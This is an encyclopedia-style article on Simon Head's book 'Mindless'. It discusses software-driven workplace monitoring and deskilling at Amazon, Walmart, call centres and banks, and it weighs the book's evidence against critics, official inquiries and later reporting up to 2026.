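# Simon Head's "Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans" (2014)

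## The book and what it means by a Computer Business System

*Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans* is a 2014 book by the British journalist and scholar Simon Head about the software that large organisations use to direct and monitor their employees. Head calls these programs Computer Business Systems, or CBSs. He argues that companies use them to speed up work and take the skill out of it, so that employees produce more without earning more.

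Head was a journalist before he was an academic. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), he reported from South East Asia for the *Financial Times* and from the United States for the *New Statesman*, and he has written for *The New York Review of Books* since 1973. He later held research posts at the Century Foundation in New York and at Oxford's Rothermere American Institute. When *Mindless* came out, he was a senior fellow at New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge and a senior member of St Antony's College, Oxford. The *Review*'s list of his essays, *Simon Head*, includes a 2004 piece on Wal-Mart, a 2007 piece headlined "They're Micromanaging Your Every Move", and a 2011 piece on British universities. The book returns to all three subjects.

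Basic Books published Head's *Mindless* on 11 February 2014. It has about 230 pages, and Aaron Hughey (2014), in *'Mindless' can be pretty depressing*, counted ten chapters and sixteen pages of notes. The second chapter, "Walmart and Amazon", covers warehouse and shop work, and the last, "Any Way Out?", discusses political remedies. The book also covers banks, hospitals, universities and call centres; the Kirkus review, *Mindless*, also lists Toyota, FedEx, UPS, Dell and the military. Most of the examples are American or British, though Hughey found others from China, Korea, Japan, Germany and Russia.

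### From the pin factory to the office

The worry behind the book is much older than the computer. In his review, *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, Robert Skidelsky traces it to Adam Smith's pin factory. Smith saw that dividing the making of a pin among several workers greatly increased output but left them ignorant, because nobody needed to know how to make a whole pin any more. Skidelsky is a political economist and the biographer of John Maynard Keynes, and he later published a different book called *Mindless*, on artificial intelligence. His review is not lenient, though it ran in April 2014 in the magazine Head writes for.

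In the 1880s and 1890s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor took the division of labour further with what he called scientific management. Head sets out the steps in his Amazon chapter, part of which ZNetwork reprinted as *Excerpted from "Mindless"*. Managers break a task into subtasks that last a few seconds each. They time workers to find the fastest way of doing each subtask, then recombine the subtasks and make the resulting "one best way" compulsory. Like Smith's pin-maker, Taylor's worker did only a small part of the whole job, but she also had no say in how to do that part, because an engineer had already decided how her hands should move.

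Head told the next part of the story in an earlier book, *The New Ruthless Economy* (2003). *Working in the digital age* (Brand, 2005) reviewed that book at length in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*. Henry Ford's engineers sometimes denied owing anything to Taylor, but they too timed every machining operation. They used gravity slides to carry each part to the next machine, which gave workers less chance to talk and made them easier for a foreman to watch. The moving assembly line then set the pace of work. By Skidelsky's figures, the labour in a Model T fell from 12.5 hours to 1.33.

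William Henry Leffingwell, an admirer of Taylor, brought the method into the office with a 1925 book on office management. He studied mail-order firms and cut the motions a clerk needed to open a piece of mail from thirteen to six, which doubled output to 200 items an hour. He sent anything that did not fit the routine to an expert. But telephone calls and filing were harder to time than opening envelopes, and offices had no conveyor belt to bring clerks the next file when they finished the last one. According to Head, this is why the white-collar assembly line had to wait some seventy years for networked computers and workflow software.

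In the 1990s, a management movement called reengineering redesigned office and service work around the computer. Its best-known text, *Reengineering the Corporation* by Michael Hammer and James Champy, praised programs at companies such as IBM and American Express that let "relatively unskilled people" perform almost as well as trained experts. Head sees this as the problem, because the skill is now in the program and the company can pay for less skilled workers. Brand adds that consultants kept Taylor's practice but avoided his term for it.

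Companies soon found they did not need to design the new routines themselves, because enterprise resource planning (ERP) packages, which run a firm's orders, stock, accounts and staff records as one system, came with routines built in. Mark Carrigan's blog post *technological drivers of institutional isomorphism* (2015) reproduces a passage from the 2003 book that reports the advice of the time, which was to stop inventing processes and buy them from SAP or Oracle. In Head's account, one consultant said that SAP sold "best-practice business processes" rather than software. Leffingwell, by contrast, had at least studied the kind of business he was reorganising. In another passage, reproduced in Carrigan's *the digitally-facilitated intensification of work* (2015), Head concludes that reengineering and ERP belong to the "old economy" despite their advanced technology, because they bring the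 standardisation and measurement of the factory to office work.

So Head had already made his main argument eleven years before *Mindless*. The earlier book applied it mainly to call centres, where software timed each call and each bathroom break, and to American managed care, in which insurers and health organisations control treatment to hold down its cost. One large Californian organisation paid its telephone clerks bonuses for keeping the average call to 3 minutes 45 seconds. Brand pointed out that Head describes the industrialisation of medicine as advancing in one place and as having failed in another. Winston Fletcher, a marketing professor who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education's *So, who is hitting your keys?* (2004), thought it was a polemic with heroes and villains, but an unusually good book.

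In *Mindless*, Head extends his account of these controls to nearly every service industry and to the middle managers who used to do the monitoring.

### The three parts of a CBS

Head admits that his subject has no settled name. In the book's opening pages, which the Canadian magazine Policy Options published as an excerpt, he takes the term "Computer Business Systems" (CBS) from economists who work on the subject. He lists enterprise systems, business process reengineering, ERP and the Balanced Scorecard as other labels for it. The list is strange because ERP is software, reengineering was a management movement, and the Balanced Scorecard is a way of choosing which results to measure. Head treats them as stages or aspects of one thing, which is defensible if that thing is a regime of control. But as a result, "CBS" sometimes means a program and sometimes a style of management that uses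 the program.

His definition is tighter than his list. As Skidelsky reports it, a CBS has three interrelated parts:

- **Computer networks** link the workstation of every employee, or group of employees, to every other. Head's example runs from a chief executive in New York to insurance claims processors in Bangalore.
- **Data warehouses** store the enormous quantities of information that managers need to follow employees' actions in real time and hold them to set measures.
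- **Expert systems** imitate human reasoning, and so take over some of the thinking in a job.

An invented example shows how they fit together. A heating company gets a call from an office block whose boiler keeps losing pressure, and an agent types up a work order. The network puts the order on the screens of a dispatcher in another city, the storeroom clerk and the technician in her van, and the regional director can also view it. The data warehouse already holds records of several thousand earlier pressure faults. Managers have learned from these that a typical repair takes 40 minutes and have set a target of 35, timed from when the technician scans the code on the boiler. The expert system, a set of rules that programmers based on experienced technicians' decisions, matches the fault to a likely cause, reserves a new valve in the storeroom and sends a list of steps to the technician's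 handset.

But she has worked in this building before, and she suspects a leaking pipe behind the plaster. Checking would take 20 minutes, and there is no step for it on the list. If she checks, the order closes late and turns red in the director's weekly table. If she changes the valve it closes on time, and the boiler loses pressure again next month under a new order number. (Head calls what she knows "practice" and the list of steps "process", a contrast on which his chapters about professional work depend.)

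People chose the figure of 35 minutes, and Head is firm that people make the rules the systems enforce. Senior executives know roughly what they want, suppliers such as IBM and SAP sell a design close to it, and the company's own designers adjust the product to local needs. He repeats the point in a 2018 essay for The New York Review of Books, writing that managers tell programmers what they want and the programmers build those preferences into algorithms. His complaint is therefore against managers, although his language about "black holes" and systems that "dominate" may suggest that it is against machines.

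Head's account of what the systems do comes largely from the trade literature of SAP, IBM and Oracle. He explains that there is little to observe directly. Anyone could film an assembly line, but the visible parts of a CBS are a windowless building full of servers, or rows of people looking at screens. Skidelsky thinks Head is too ready to assume that the systems work as the manuals describe, and would have liked him to question the designers or work undercover in a warehouse. This is a serious objection, because a company selling a monitoring system has every reason to describe it as all-seeing. A manual for the boiler firm's software would not mention that technicians had learned to close an order first and finish the job afterwards. The Amazon chapter is better supported, since Head draws on newspaper investigations and workers' own accounts.

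### People as symbols on a screen

The red line in the director's table is an example of what Head calls an "electronic representation", meaning the numbers, code words and geometrical shapes that stand for people on managers' screens. The director has never met the technician, and he will decide about her from a row of figures that has a column for minutes but none for the pipe behind the plaster. According to Skidelsky, Head sees middle managers increasingly reduced to such figures too, judged by the same measures of time and performance they once applied to their subordinates.

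Head's 2018 essay gives a more literal example. The Boston company Humanyze sells badges that record how often their wearers speak, in what tone and with what body language. Its software draws each wearer as a small circle on the edge of a sphere. Straight lines join the circles, and the lines are thicker where the software rates a relationship as better. Alex Pentland of MIT, a co-founder of the company, had described using such diagrams on an eight-person team at a meeting in Japan. On the first day the lines from two members, both Japanese, were thin. By the seventh day the two were "contributing more". Head suspects that managers had been nudging them in the meantime. The thickness of the lines doesn't show whether the meeting went any better.

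Another of his examples reduces a person to one number. The software firm Volometrix, which Microsoft bought in 2015, calculated a "Network Efficiency Index":

index = hours spent emailing and meeting colleagues ÷ number of network connections

An employee who spends 60 hours and makes 20 connections scores 3 hours per connection. To count as a connection, a colleague had to, among other things, interact with the employee at least twice a month in groups of five people or fewer. A colleague whom the employee consults once a month for a whole afternoon therefore adds to the hours but not to the connections. The score is less objective than it looks because it depends on thresholds that somebody chose.

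### Neither a robot nor a tool

Head distinguishes these systems from two more familiar kinds of machine. The first kind replaces a worker, as the automatic machine tools of the 1950s did. With a CBS, a worker still fits the valve or talks to the caller, but the system controls how she does it. The second kind is a tool that its user controls, which Head associates with Steve Jobs and the iPad. He says this relationship is reversed on the production side of information technology, where the system controls the employee.

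The same software can fall on either side of that second line. Head observes that Goldman Sachs's private bankers, who look after very rich clients, use information systems to support their judgment but have no scripts to follow. The boiler company could send its technician the history of the fault and leave the diagnosis to her.

Skidelsky doubts that the first distinction will last long. If a company has already reduced a job to following rules, a machine can follow them. He points out that Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. On that view, a CBS is a step toward replacing the worker, a possibility Skidelsky says Head never addresses.

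### The military chapter and the charge of scatter

Not every reader saw how the book's material fits together. Deane Barker, in a short review on his website, also titled *Mindless*, calls the book "scattered" and complains that Head gives all sorts of examples without building a single argument. He was especially puzzled by a passage on the Cold War in the middle of the book, which he could not relate to the rest. Paul Duguid, who writes on information technology, saw the variety as a merit. Endorsements are rarely critical, but his, on the publisher's page, specifically praises the case studies as "impressively unpredictable".

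Barker has a point, since ten chapters in about 230 pages leave little room for any one industry. But Head claims that a single form of control has spread across most of the economy, and one case study could not show that, however thorough it was.

Skidelsky reports that Head traces CBSs to the armed forces' need to control the battlefield, which came before any use in business. If that is right, central command was the purpose from the start, and the loss of discretion lower down follows from that purpose rather than from clumsy office software. Head also describes military use as current, naming the fighting of America's wars in his opening pages among the activities that CBSs now direct.

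*Corporate War-Rooms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh, independently supports part of this. It traces the spread of military ideas of information, systems and control into the administration of American companies between 1959 and 1968. The spread of ideas is easier to establish than a line of descent from battlefield computers to the packages that SAP and Oracle were selling thirty years later.

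## Control of warehouse and shop work at Walmart and Amazon

After researching Walmart in the early 2000s, Head decided that it was the most ruthless corporation in America. Ten years later he saw Amazon as a strong challenger. In the chapter that ZNetwork reprinted, he calls Amazon's employee monitoring "the most oppressive I have ever come across". Hughey misquotes this as "the most impressive", but Bethune's review in Maclean's has the correct word. Salon ran an excerpt on 23 February 2014. Issuepedia (2014) lists its headline as "Worse than Wal-Mart", which is a stronger claim than Head's.

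### How a target reaches the worker

Amazon's managers start as Taylor did, by timing each small step of a task, usually in seconds. Amazon's chief of operations, Mark Onetto, explained the next stage to business students at the University of Virginia in December 2009. Managers watch a line at work and draw a "process map" of it. They go back to look for waste, then draw a new map with faster times. Amazon brought in Toyota veterans to help, and Onetto called them "insultants" because "they are really not nice".

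At Amazon's warehouse in Rugeley, England, each worker carried a small satellite-navigation computer that showed her the route for shelving a batch of goods and the time allowed for the trip. The device measured whether she met the target, and managers could see the result while she was still walking. If she fell behind, she got a text message telling her to catch up or suffer the consequences. In a March 2014 interview with Manuela Hoelterhoff of Bloomberg, Head said that the machine beeps when a worker is going to miss her time, and that an overseer may threaten her with a demerit for being ten seconds over. Amazon fires workers who get enough demerits, or "points".

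Kate Salasky worked shifts of up to eleven hours at Amazon's warehouse in Allentown, Pennsylvania, and spent most of that time walking. In March 2011 her manager wrote in a message that she had been unproductive for several minutes of her shift, and Amazon eventually dismissed her. Taylor's foreman could time a worker only while he stood nearby with a stopwatch, but a networked device times every trip by every worker and keeps the record, so a manager can notice a few lost minutes in an eleven-hour shift without leaving his desk. The blog post *amazons almost 21st century sweatshops* (2014) quotes Head as saying that Walmart and Amazon depend on unskilled labour much as the sweatshops of a century ago did, but that their managers can track workers and speed them up in ways that the sweatshop managers "could only dream of".

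Even so, Amazon kept its foremen. An anonymous student who packed parcels at Augsburg, in southern Germany, described machines that measured the packers' hourly output and weighed each finished package to check that it had been packed in the prescribed way. She also described six overseers, who told workers off for talking or stopping to catch their breath. The overseers recorded how often packers went to the bathroom and questioned anyone who had not used the nearest one. The machines could detect that a packer had slowed down, but people were still needed to find out why.

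### Rising targets

Mark Zweifel, who was twenty-two, unloaded and scanned boxes at Allentown. After he had worked there for six months, managers told him without warning or explanation that his target had doubled from 250 units an hour to 500, or one every seven seconds. He met the new target, but older workers on the line could not, and he saw most of them lose their jobs.

A temporary worker in his fifties at the same warehouse had to pick 1,200 items in a ten-hour shift, or one every 30 seconds. He walked thirteen to fifteen miles a day and got down on his hands and knees 250 to 300 times. When Amazon dismissed him for slowness, only three of the hundred temporary workers who had started with him were left. Another Allentown picker, Stephen Dallal, said that his target rose from 75 items an hour to 100 and then to 150. The first man's target works out to 120 an hour, which is consistent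 with Dallal's account.

Managers set some of these targets by studying the line, as Onetto described. They simply announced others, a practice Head compares to the Soviet workplace under Stalin. Whichever method they used at Allentown, managers decided to raise the target from 250 to 500, and the software let them enforce it.

A similar pattern appears at Foxconn, whose Chinese factories assemble electronics for companies such as Apple. Skidelsky quotes research which found that, if workers there can finish their quota, the target goes up "day by day until the capacity of the workers is maximised". Workers who get faster with practice soon lose the benefit, so they have good reason to hide how fast they can go, and their managers then have good reason to watch them more closely. Head writes, however, that the pressures on Chinese workers, who are subject to the arbitrary powers of the state,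 "have no parallel at Amazon".

The chapter's worst episode took place at Amazon's Allentown warehouse in the summer of 2011. The warehouse had no air conditioning, and Amazon refused to open the loading doors at either end because it feared theft. On 2 June an employee told the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that the heat index had reached 102°F (39°C) and that fifteen workers had collapsed. Eight days later an emergency-room doctor called OSHA's complaints line to report several patients with heat injuries. On 25 July, with the temperature at 110°F (43°C), a security guard reported seeing two pregnant women taken to a nursing station. Ambulances waited outside all day on five hot days that June and July.

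Vickie Mortimer, the warehouse's general manager, replied for Amazon that the safety and welfare of employees was its "number-one priority". The company had given out 2,000 cooling bandannas, one for every employee, and cooling vests for people in the dock and trailer yard. In the reply as Head quotes it, Mortimer does not mention the doors or the pace of work, which he says did not slow.

The complaints are some of the strongest evidence in the chapter because an employee, a doctor and a guard made them to a regulator separately and at the time. They are weaker evidence about software, since a warehouse with paper records could also have kept its doors shut. The episode mainly shows how unwilling Amazon's managers were to slow the work down. Kathleen Geier, who retold the story in Washington Monthly, wondered why Amazon didn't have as bad a reputation among progressives as Walmart, and suspected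 it was because Amazon's customers were better off.

### Walmart and the Panopticon

Walmart's system was called Task Manager. *Simulated Management and Labor Dignity* (Phillips, 2021), an undergraduate essay, draws on Head's description of the system, which assigns employees tasks, sets a time for each and reports whether they met it. Head calls it "an object of scorn among thousands of Walmart associates". Phillips, who had worked in a supermarket, mentions an allowance of fifteen minutes to stock a whole shoe department, and says the system led to long queues and unstocked shelves. The Kirkus review, however, reads the same book as showing that Walmart gets "spectacular results" from its targets and monitoring. Both could be right if each employee handles more goods but there are too few employees to fill the shelves.

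Besides using software, Walmart kept control by opposing unions. Head told Hoelterhoff that every store manager had a hotline to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, and had to use it if employees showed signs of organising, such as whispering to one another. When a store in Quebec unionised, Walmart closed it. In an earlier essay for The New York Review of Books, Head had described Walmart's method as a mixture of information technology, fast productivity growth and a "harsh, often punitive work regime".

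Head compares this surveillance to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a circular prison with a central tower from which one watchman could observe any inmate without the inmate knowing whether he was looking. Amazon's Augsburg warehouse had a similar vantage point, a bridge from which an overseer could look down on the packers. The comparison fits the handheld device less well, because Bentham's prisoners had to behave in case the watchman was looking, whereas workers know from the beep that the device measures every trip.

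Head uses the same image for the military origins of these systems. He told Hoelterhoff that the commander of America's nuclear forces had a "panoptic view" of his whole sector in real time, and that the first civilian system of this kind was the American Airlines reservation system of 1962. Tracking bookings, though, is quite different from timing a person's walk to a shelf.

### Head's sources

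*Mindless* relies mostly on other people's reporting about Amazon. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* described the devices at Rugeley. The student's account of Augsburg appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a conservative paper that does not usually look for abuses by large companies. The heat story comes from Spencer Soper's prizewinning series in the Allentown *Morning Call*. The writer Vanessa Veselka worked at the Seattle warehouse while secretly trying to organise a union. Management's side comes from Onetto's lecture.

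The chapter draws on workers' accounts, such as their descriptions of kneeling 300 times a day, so Skidelsky's complaint that Head takes engineering manuals for reality largely doesn't apply to this chapter. Head did not go undercover, as the journalist Carole Cadwalladr did at Amazon, but Veselka had done something close to it, so he had that kind of evidence at second hand.

The other half of the complaint, that Head should have questioned the designers, is harder to answer. A designer could have explained how Amazon arrived at 500 units an hour, or how many points led to a worker's dismissal. Workers' accounts can't establish either, and people who talk to reporters are probably more likely than their colleagues to have been fired. Three temporary workers out of a hundred kept their jobs, but that figure doesn't show how many of the others Amazon dismissed and how many left.

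Head also combines reports from different warehouses to describe how a timed task leads to dismissal. The route and the target time come from Rugeley, Salasky's warning and dismissal from Pennsylvania, and the overseers from Bavaria. All of them quite likely belonged to one system, since Amazon runs its warehouses to a common method. But reports from a handful of warehouses can't support his statement that the tagging was in use at Amazon centres worldwide. A BBC documentary filmed secretly at Swansea in November 2013, which he cites in a later essay, added evidence from one more warehouse.

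### Quotas and monitoring since the book

California was the first state to act, passing a law in 2021. According to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, it requires certain warehouses to give employees advance notice of any productivity quota and any penalty for missing it. Knowledge at Wharton's *What's wrong with labor algorithms* adds that the law was aimed directly at Amazon and bars companies from using algorithms to track rest breaks and from firing workers who miss unsafe quotas. Other states followed, most recently Rhode Island. Under a law like this, Amazon could still have doubled Zweifel's target if the new one was safe, but it would have had to tell him beforehand. In New York, Amazon union members won a state investigation of their warehouse, though not yet a finding, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

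Seven members of the European Parliament's employment committee visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland in late October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026), workers told them that opaque algorithms keep raising the company's expectations. Li Andersson, the left-wing MEP who led the visit, summed up the complaint as "the faster you work, you are rewarded with having to work even faster". The pattern is the same as at Foxconn, except that managers may no longer need to announce each increase.

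The committee's report found a stark gap between what managers and workers said. Andersson and Johannes Anttila give the same account first-hand in Jacobin's *In Europe, Too, Amazon's Warehouses Are a Dystopia* (2026). The visitors could confirm for themselves only that the work was physically demanding and that its pace had intensified with automation.

Amazon denies monitoring individual employees. It told The Brussels Times that its workplaces are "modern, safe" and that it engages constructively with works councils. The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon finally faces EU lawmakers over warehouse conditions* reports that Amazon also denied such monitoring at a parliamentary hearing in January 2026, but did not explain how it uses technology to set productivity targets. The denial is hard to reconcile with a Scientific American report that handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation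 software continuously track many Amazon warehouse workers. Perhaps the two sides mean different things by monitoring. A warehouse has to scan each item to track its location, but those scans also become a record of each worker's activity once someone sorts them by employee name.

*Life in the Amazon Panopticon* reports a UNI Global Union survey of more than 2,000 people in eight countries who said they worked for Amazon. A majority thought the company's monitoring was excessive. But the union federation recruited respondents through social media advertisements and worker organisations, which are likely to attract discontented workers.

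In a 2025 review of studies on employee monitoring, the psychologist Cornelius König of Saarland University found little evidence that it improves performance, according to Scientific American. If that holds in warehouses, it weakens Amazon's case for monitoring and, to a lesser extent, Head's argument, which assumes that the systems raise output. Targets backed by the threat of dismissal may still raise output, even if monitoring alone does not.

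Governments are now considering rules for far more than warehouses. Poland Insight (2026) cites an OECD survey that put average uptake of algorithmic management tools at 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The European Parliament called for safeguards on such tools in December 2025, and on 15 December 2026 the European Commission is due to publish a Quality Jobs Act that covers them.

### Will robots take these jobs?

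Skidelsky took Amazon's purchase of Kiva as a sign that robots would "surely" take over its warehouse jobs eventually. He thought people were still walking fifteen miles a day only because they were, for the time being, cheaper than robots.

Robots have not yet replaced Amazon's human workers. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and, citing its 2025 annual report, more than 1.5 million employees. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks Amazon may have as many as 1.5 million robots, or about one for each employee. Hale (2026), in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*, reports that Amazon announced record Christmas hiring in October 2026.

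Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. By late February 2026 it was no longer using Blue Jay in its operations, though it was keeping the underlying technology, according to an update to Amazon's own announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

However, headcount is a weak test of the prediction. The 1.5 million include people who don't work in warehouses, and Amazon ships far more than it did in 2012, so growth could hide a steep fall in the labour needed for each parcel. Skidelsky also gave no date. In International Business Times UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), a senior manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, answers "Who knows?" when asked whether robots could eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own.

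Hundreds of robots carry goods and sort packages at Amazon's Tracy warehouse. Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, reports that people there now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. These jobs require more judgment than walking a prescribed route, which counts against Head's claim that smarter machines make dumber humans, at least for the workers who get them.

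The evidence on how robots affect the warehouse workers who remain is mixed. IT之家 describes an April 2025 study in the *ILR Review* that compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. Severe injuries were 40% lower at the robotic sites, but minor injuries of the kind caused by repetitive movement were 77% higher. In Reddit posts the researchers read, Amazon workers described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally draining, because the work was faster and more repetitive. So the robots took over much of the walking and lifting, as Skidelsky expected, but workers have to keep up with them, which is closer to what Head described.

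### From the warehouse to the office

In a 2018 essay for The New York Review of Books, Head describes the same methods in office work, where they are called "people analytics". He begins with the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild's 1983 study of the "emotional labor" of airline stewardesses. Their managers wanted constant cheerfulness but were not on the plane, so they had to depend on passengers' reports and the occasional spy. Head argues that sociometric badges like Humanyze's have since given managers the direct monitoring they lacked. One Humanyze client built a robotic coffee machine that used badge data to find a group that needed to talk more, then wheeled itself over to serve them.

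Behavox, a company that monitors bank employees, offers its clients "emotion recognition" on telephone calls and looks for behaviour that departs from the norm. A Bloomberg report that Head quotes gives as examples shouting down the phone, logging on in the middle of the night and visiting the restroom more often than colleagues do. The restroom visits of packers at Augsburg were also scrutinised.

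Head holds that the intelligence in such systems is only that "of corporate managers with certain ideas about how their subordinates should behave". This describes a target time or a badge score well, but it describes Behavox less well, because there a manager decides to look for unusual behaviour and the data determine what counts as unusual. The system can treat a trip to the restroom as suspicious even if nobody ever thought it was. The manager is still responsible for using the system, but he may not be able to say what it will treat as unusual.

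Skidelsky's complaint about manuals applies more to this essay than to the Amazon chapter. Much of Head's evidence that the systems can track everything comes from the companies that sell them. Hubstaff, for example, boasts that employers can monitor "almost 100 percent" of what employees do. His evidence on health effects is stronger. He cites a University of Wisconsin study of seven AT&T companies, which linked the introduction of intense monitoring to a 27% rise in shoulder pain or stiffness and a 21% rise in back pain.

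The essay also describes how Amazon measured its middle managers without sensors. Managers could use a program called the Anytime Feedback Tool to send their bosses anonymous criticism of colleagues, who had no chance to respond. Those with the weakest records risked dismissal each year. Workers told *The New York Times* that cliques used the tool to lower a rival's rating and protect themselves.

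Office staff could sometimes refuse monitoring. In January 2016, journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* in London found small black boxes under their desks that used heat and motion sensors to detect whether anyone was sitting there. Their union objected, and management removed the boxes.

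## Judgment in finance, medicine, universities and customer service

Science News, in its review of *Mindless*, retells Head's story of phoning Microsoft with a computer problem. The Microsoft agent was free to talk him through it, and they moved quickly toward a solution. Then a hardware fault turned up and Toshiba joined the call. Progress stopped because the Toshiba agent had to follow a script and couldn't address the underlying problem.

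Head explains the difference by distinguishing process, "a series of operations and how they relate to one another", from practice, the "accumulation of tacit knowledge and skill" that employees bring to their tasks. In automated systems, he writes, process pushes practice aside. The Microsoft agent could listen to an answer, drop one guess and try another, while the Toshiba agent may have known just as much but had no chance to use that knowledge.

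Head thinks CBSs do the most harm in work that involves dealing with people. His publisher calls them "especially dysfunctional" in health care, education, customer relations and human resources. Customers and patients constantly ask questions that the system's designers failed to foresee, a problem that doesn't arise with parcels in a warehouse.

One phone call is weak evidence, especially since Head made it himself and the hardware fault may have been harder to fix. According to *Working in the digital age*, Head found stronger evidence in his 2003 book: call centres that trained their agents thoroughly kept them longer and did better, while those that pressed agents hard to stick to the rules had very high turnover. A company with high turnover always has novices on the phones, and novices need scripts. So a script may well improve the average call at such a company, even if it is also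 one of the reasons the experienced agents left.

### Flight attendants' smiles

Airlines have tried to manage friendliness too. Skidelsky reports that experts can calculate how much flight attendants need to smile for passengers to feel pampered. Some attendants were encouraged to cheer themselves up by thinking of pleasant past experiences, but they started daydreaming and became less efficient.

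He also says that flight attendants at Cathay Pacific threatened a "smile strike" in 2012 over attempts to speed up their work, but the dispute was about pay. According to ABC News' *No Smiles or Booze on Cathay Pacific This Holiday Season* (2012), the union wanted a 5% raise and the airline offered 2%. The union's general secretary, Tsang Kwok-fung, said that members might stop smiling at passengers or serving alcohol or meals. The union later decided not to strike over Christmas and New Year (Cathay Pacific, 2012).

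The episode therefore offers little evidence about speed-up or software, but it shows that the attendants saw smiling as part of the work they sold and thought they could withhold it as easily as a drink.

### How mortgages became CDOs

Head's largest case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *Goldman Sachs' sick con* (2014), a book excerpt in Salon, he describes Wall Street's mortgage business as a "virtual assembly line" of eight kinds of firm. A broker found a borrower, and a mortgage bank made the loan and bundled it with others. Investors then bought mortgage-backed securities, which entitled them to a share of the borrowers' monthly payments.

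Banks divided these securities into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche were paid first and holders of the bottom tranche took the first losses, which made the lower tranches hard to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, banks solved this by buying lower tranches of many securities, pooling them, and dividing the pool into new tranches. The result was called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Although a CDO consisted mostly of low-rated tranches, the rating agencies gave most of it their top grade, AAA.

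They justified the grade by assuming that the securities were unlikely to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds two securities, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if both fail. The chance of that is one in a hundred if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the two always fail together. When house prices fell across the country, the real securities failed at roughly the same time.

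Head says that automation replaced slow, careful judgment at three points on the line:

- **Lending.** Lenders relied on the FICO score, a number that rates a borrower's creditworthiness. Head says system designers could game it to show that an immigrant worker earning $20,000 a year could handle a $300,000 mortgage.
- **Rating.** The agencies treated subprime borrowers, meaning those with poor credit, as if they were small businesses. They looked up how often small businesses had failed and concluded that few of the borrowers would default.
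- **Measuring risk.** Banks assessed CDOs with "value at risk", an estimate of how much a holding could lose under all but the most unusual conditions. The writer Nassim Taleb had called it "charlatanism" a decade earlier because it made no allowance for the exceptional.

### What the official inquiries found

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission agreed with part of this in 2011. It concluded that banks and rating agencies had embraced mathematical models, "replacing judgment in too many instances". But it blamed the crisis on "human action and inaction", and expressly not on "computer models gone haywire". Head could accept both statements, since he holds that executives write the rules that the software enforces. Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that four members of the commission dissented.

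The commission's findings about the rating agency Moody's are more awkward for Head. To rate a CDO, Moody's took the grades it had already given to the securities inside and did not look at the mortgages underneath. This is a good example of process replacing practice. But Moody's also needed to estimate how likely the securities were to fail together, and it had no good data on that. Gary Witt, a former manager there, told the commission that Moody's based these estimates on how related its analysts thought the securities were, and in effect "made them up". So a crucial number in the supposedly automatic calculation was a bad human guess. Witt later tried to check the assumptions behind a few CDOs, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

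Incentives mattered as well. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) summarises a two-year bipartisan inquiry. The banks that issued CDOs paid the rating agencies up to $750,000 to rate each one, and agency staff delayed tougher criteria to protect market share. The agencies later downgraded to junk over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. At Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, the chief credit officer did exercise judgment, but complained that sales staff continually thwarted attempts at more disciplined lending.

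Econlib's *Computer Models* (2010), a reply to a similar argument about lending by computer, points out that the mortgage industry also stopped requiring borrowers to document their finances, which in 1991 had looked like an invitation to fraud. Lenders could make that change without computers. Econlib grants that credit scoring may have made lenders overconfident, which is probably the most that this part of Head's case can support.

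### Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs is an odd example for *Mindless* to use, because by Head's own account its executives saw the crash coming. In December 2006 the chief financial officer, David Viniar, reviewed the bank's mortgage holdings and decided they were too risky. The next day he wrote to a colleague that there would be "very good opportunities" as the market got worse. In February 2007 the chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, asked whether the bank was doing enough to sell off its "cats and dogs".

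Goldman stopped buying new loans and sold many of those it had, which Head doesn't object to. But Goldman also kept creating and selling CDOs while it bought credit default swaps, a form of insurance that pays out when a security fails. Head compares this to a carmaker that discovers its engines are faulty, ships the cars to unsuspecting farmers in Kentucky and Tennessee, and takes out insurance that pays the company whenever a car breaks down.

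The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations supports Head on this. Goldman told buyers of a CDO called Hudson that its interests were "aligned" with theirs, although it held the entire bet against the CDO. At the hearings in April 2010 (Head says October), Blankfein argued that Goldman was a market maker, a dealer that buys from sellers and sells to buyers and has no duty to share its opinions. Head replies that Goldman underwrote the new CDOs, and that underwriters have to disclose more. In July 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle regulators' charges over another CDO, Abacus.

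The Institute for New Economic Thinking summarises Head as saying that Goldman's traders and managers relied so heavily on algorithms that they abdicated personal responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the excerpt, in which the three top executives "knew everything that mattered (and in real time)". Head's explanation is that the traders lived in a closed world of electronic images and lost sight of the people behind them. They may have lost sight of the families with the mortgages, but that doesn't explain why the bank deliberately misled its own clients. If anything, the case supports his claim that these systems concentrate knowledge at the top, since Goldman's leaders had excellent information and used it against their customers.

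### Research assessment in Britain

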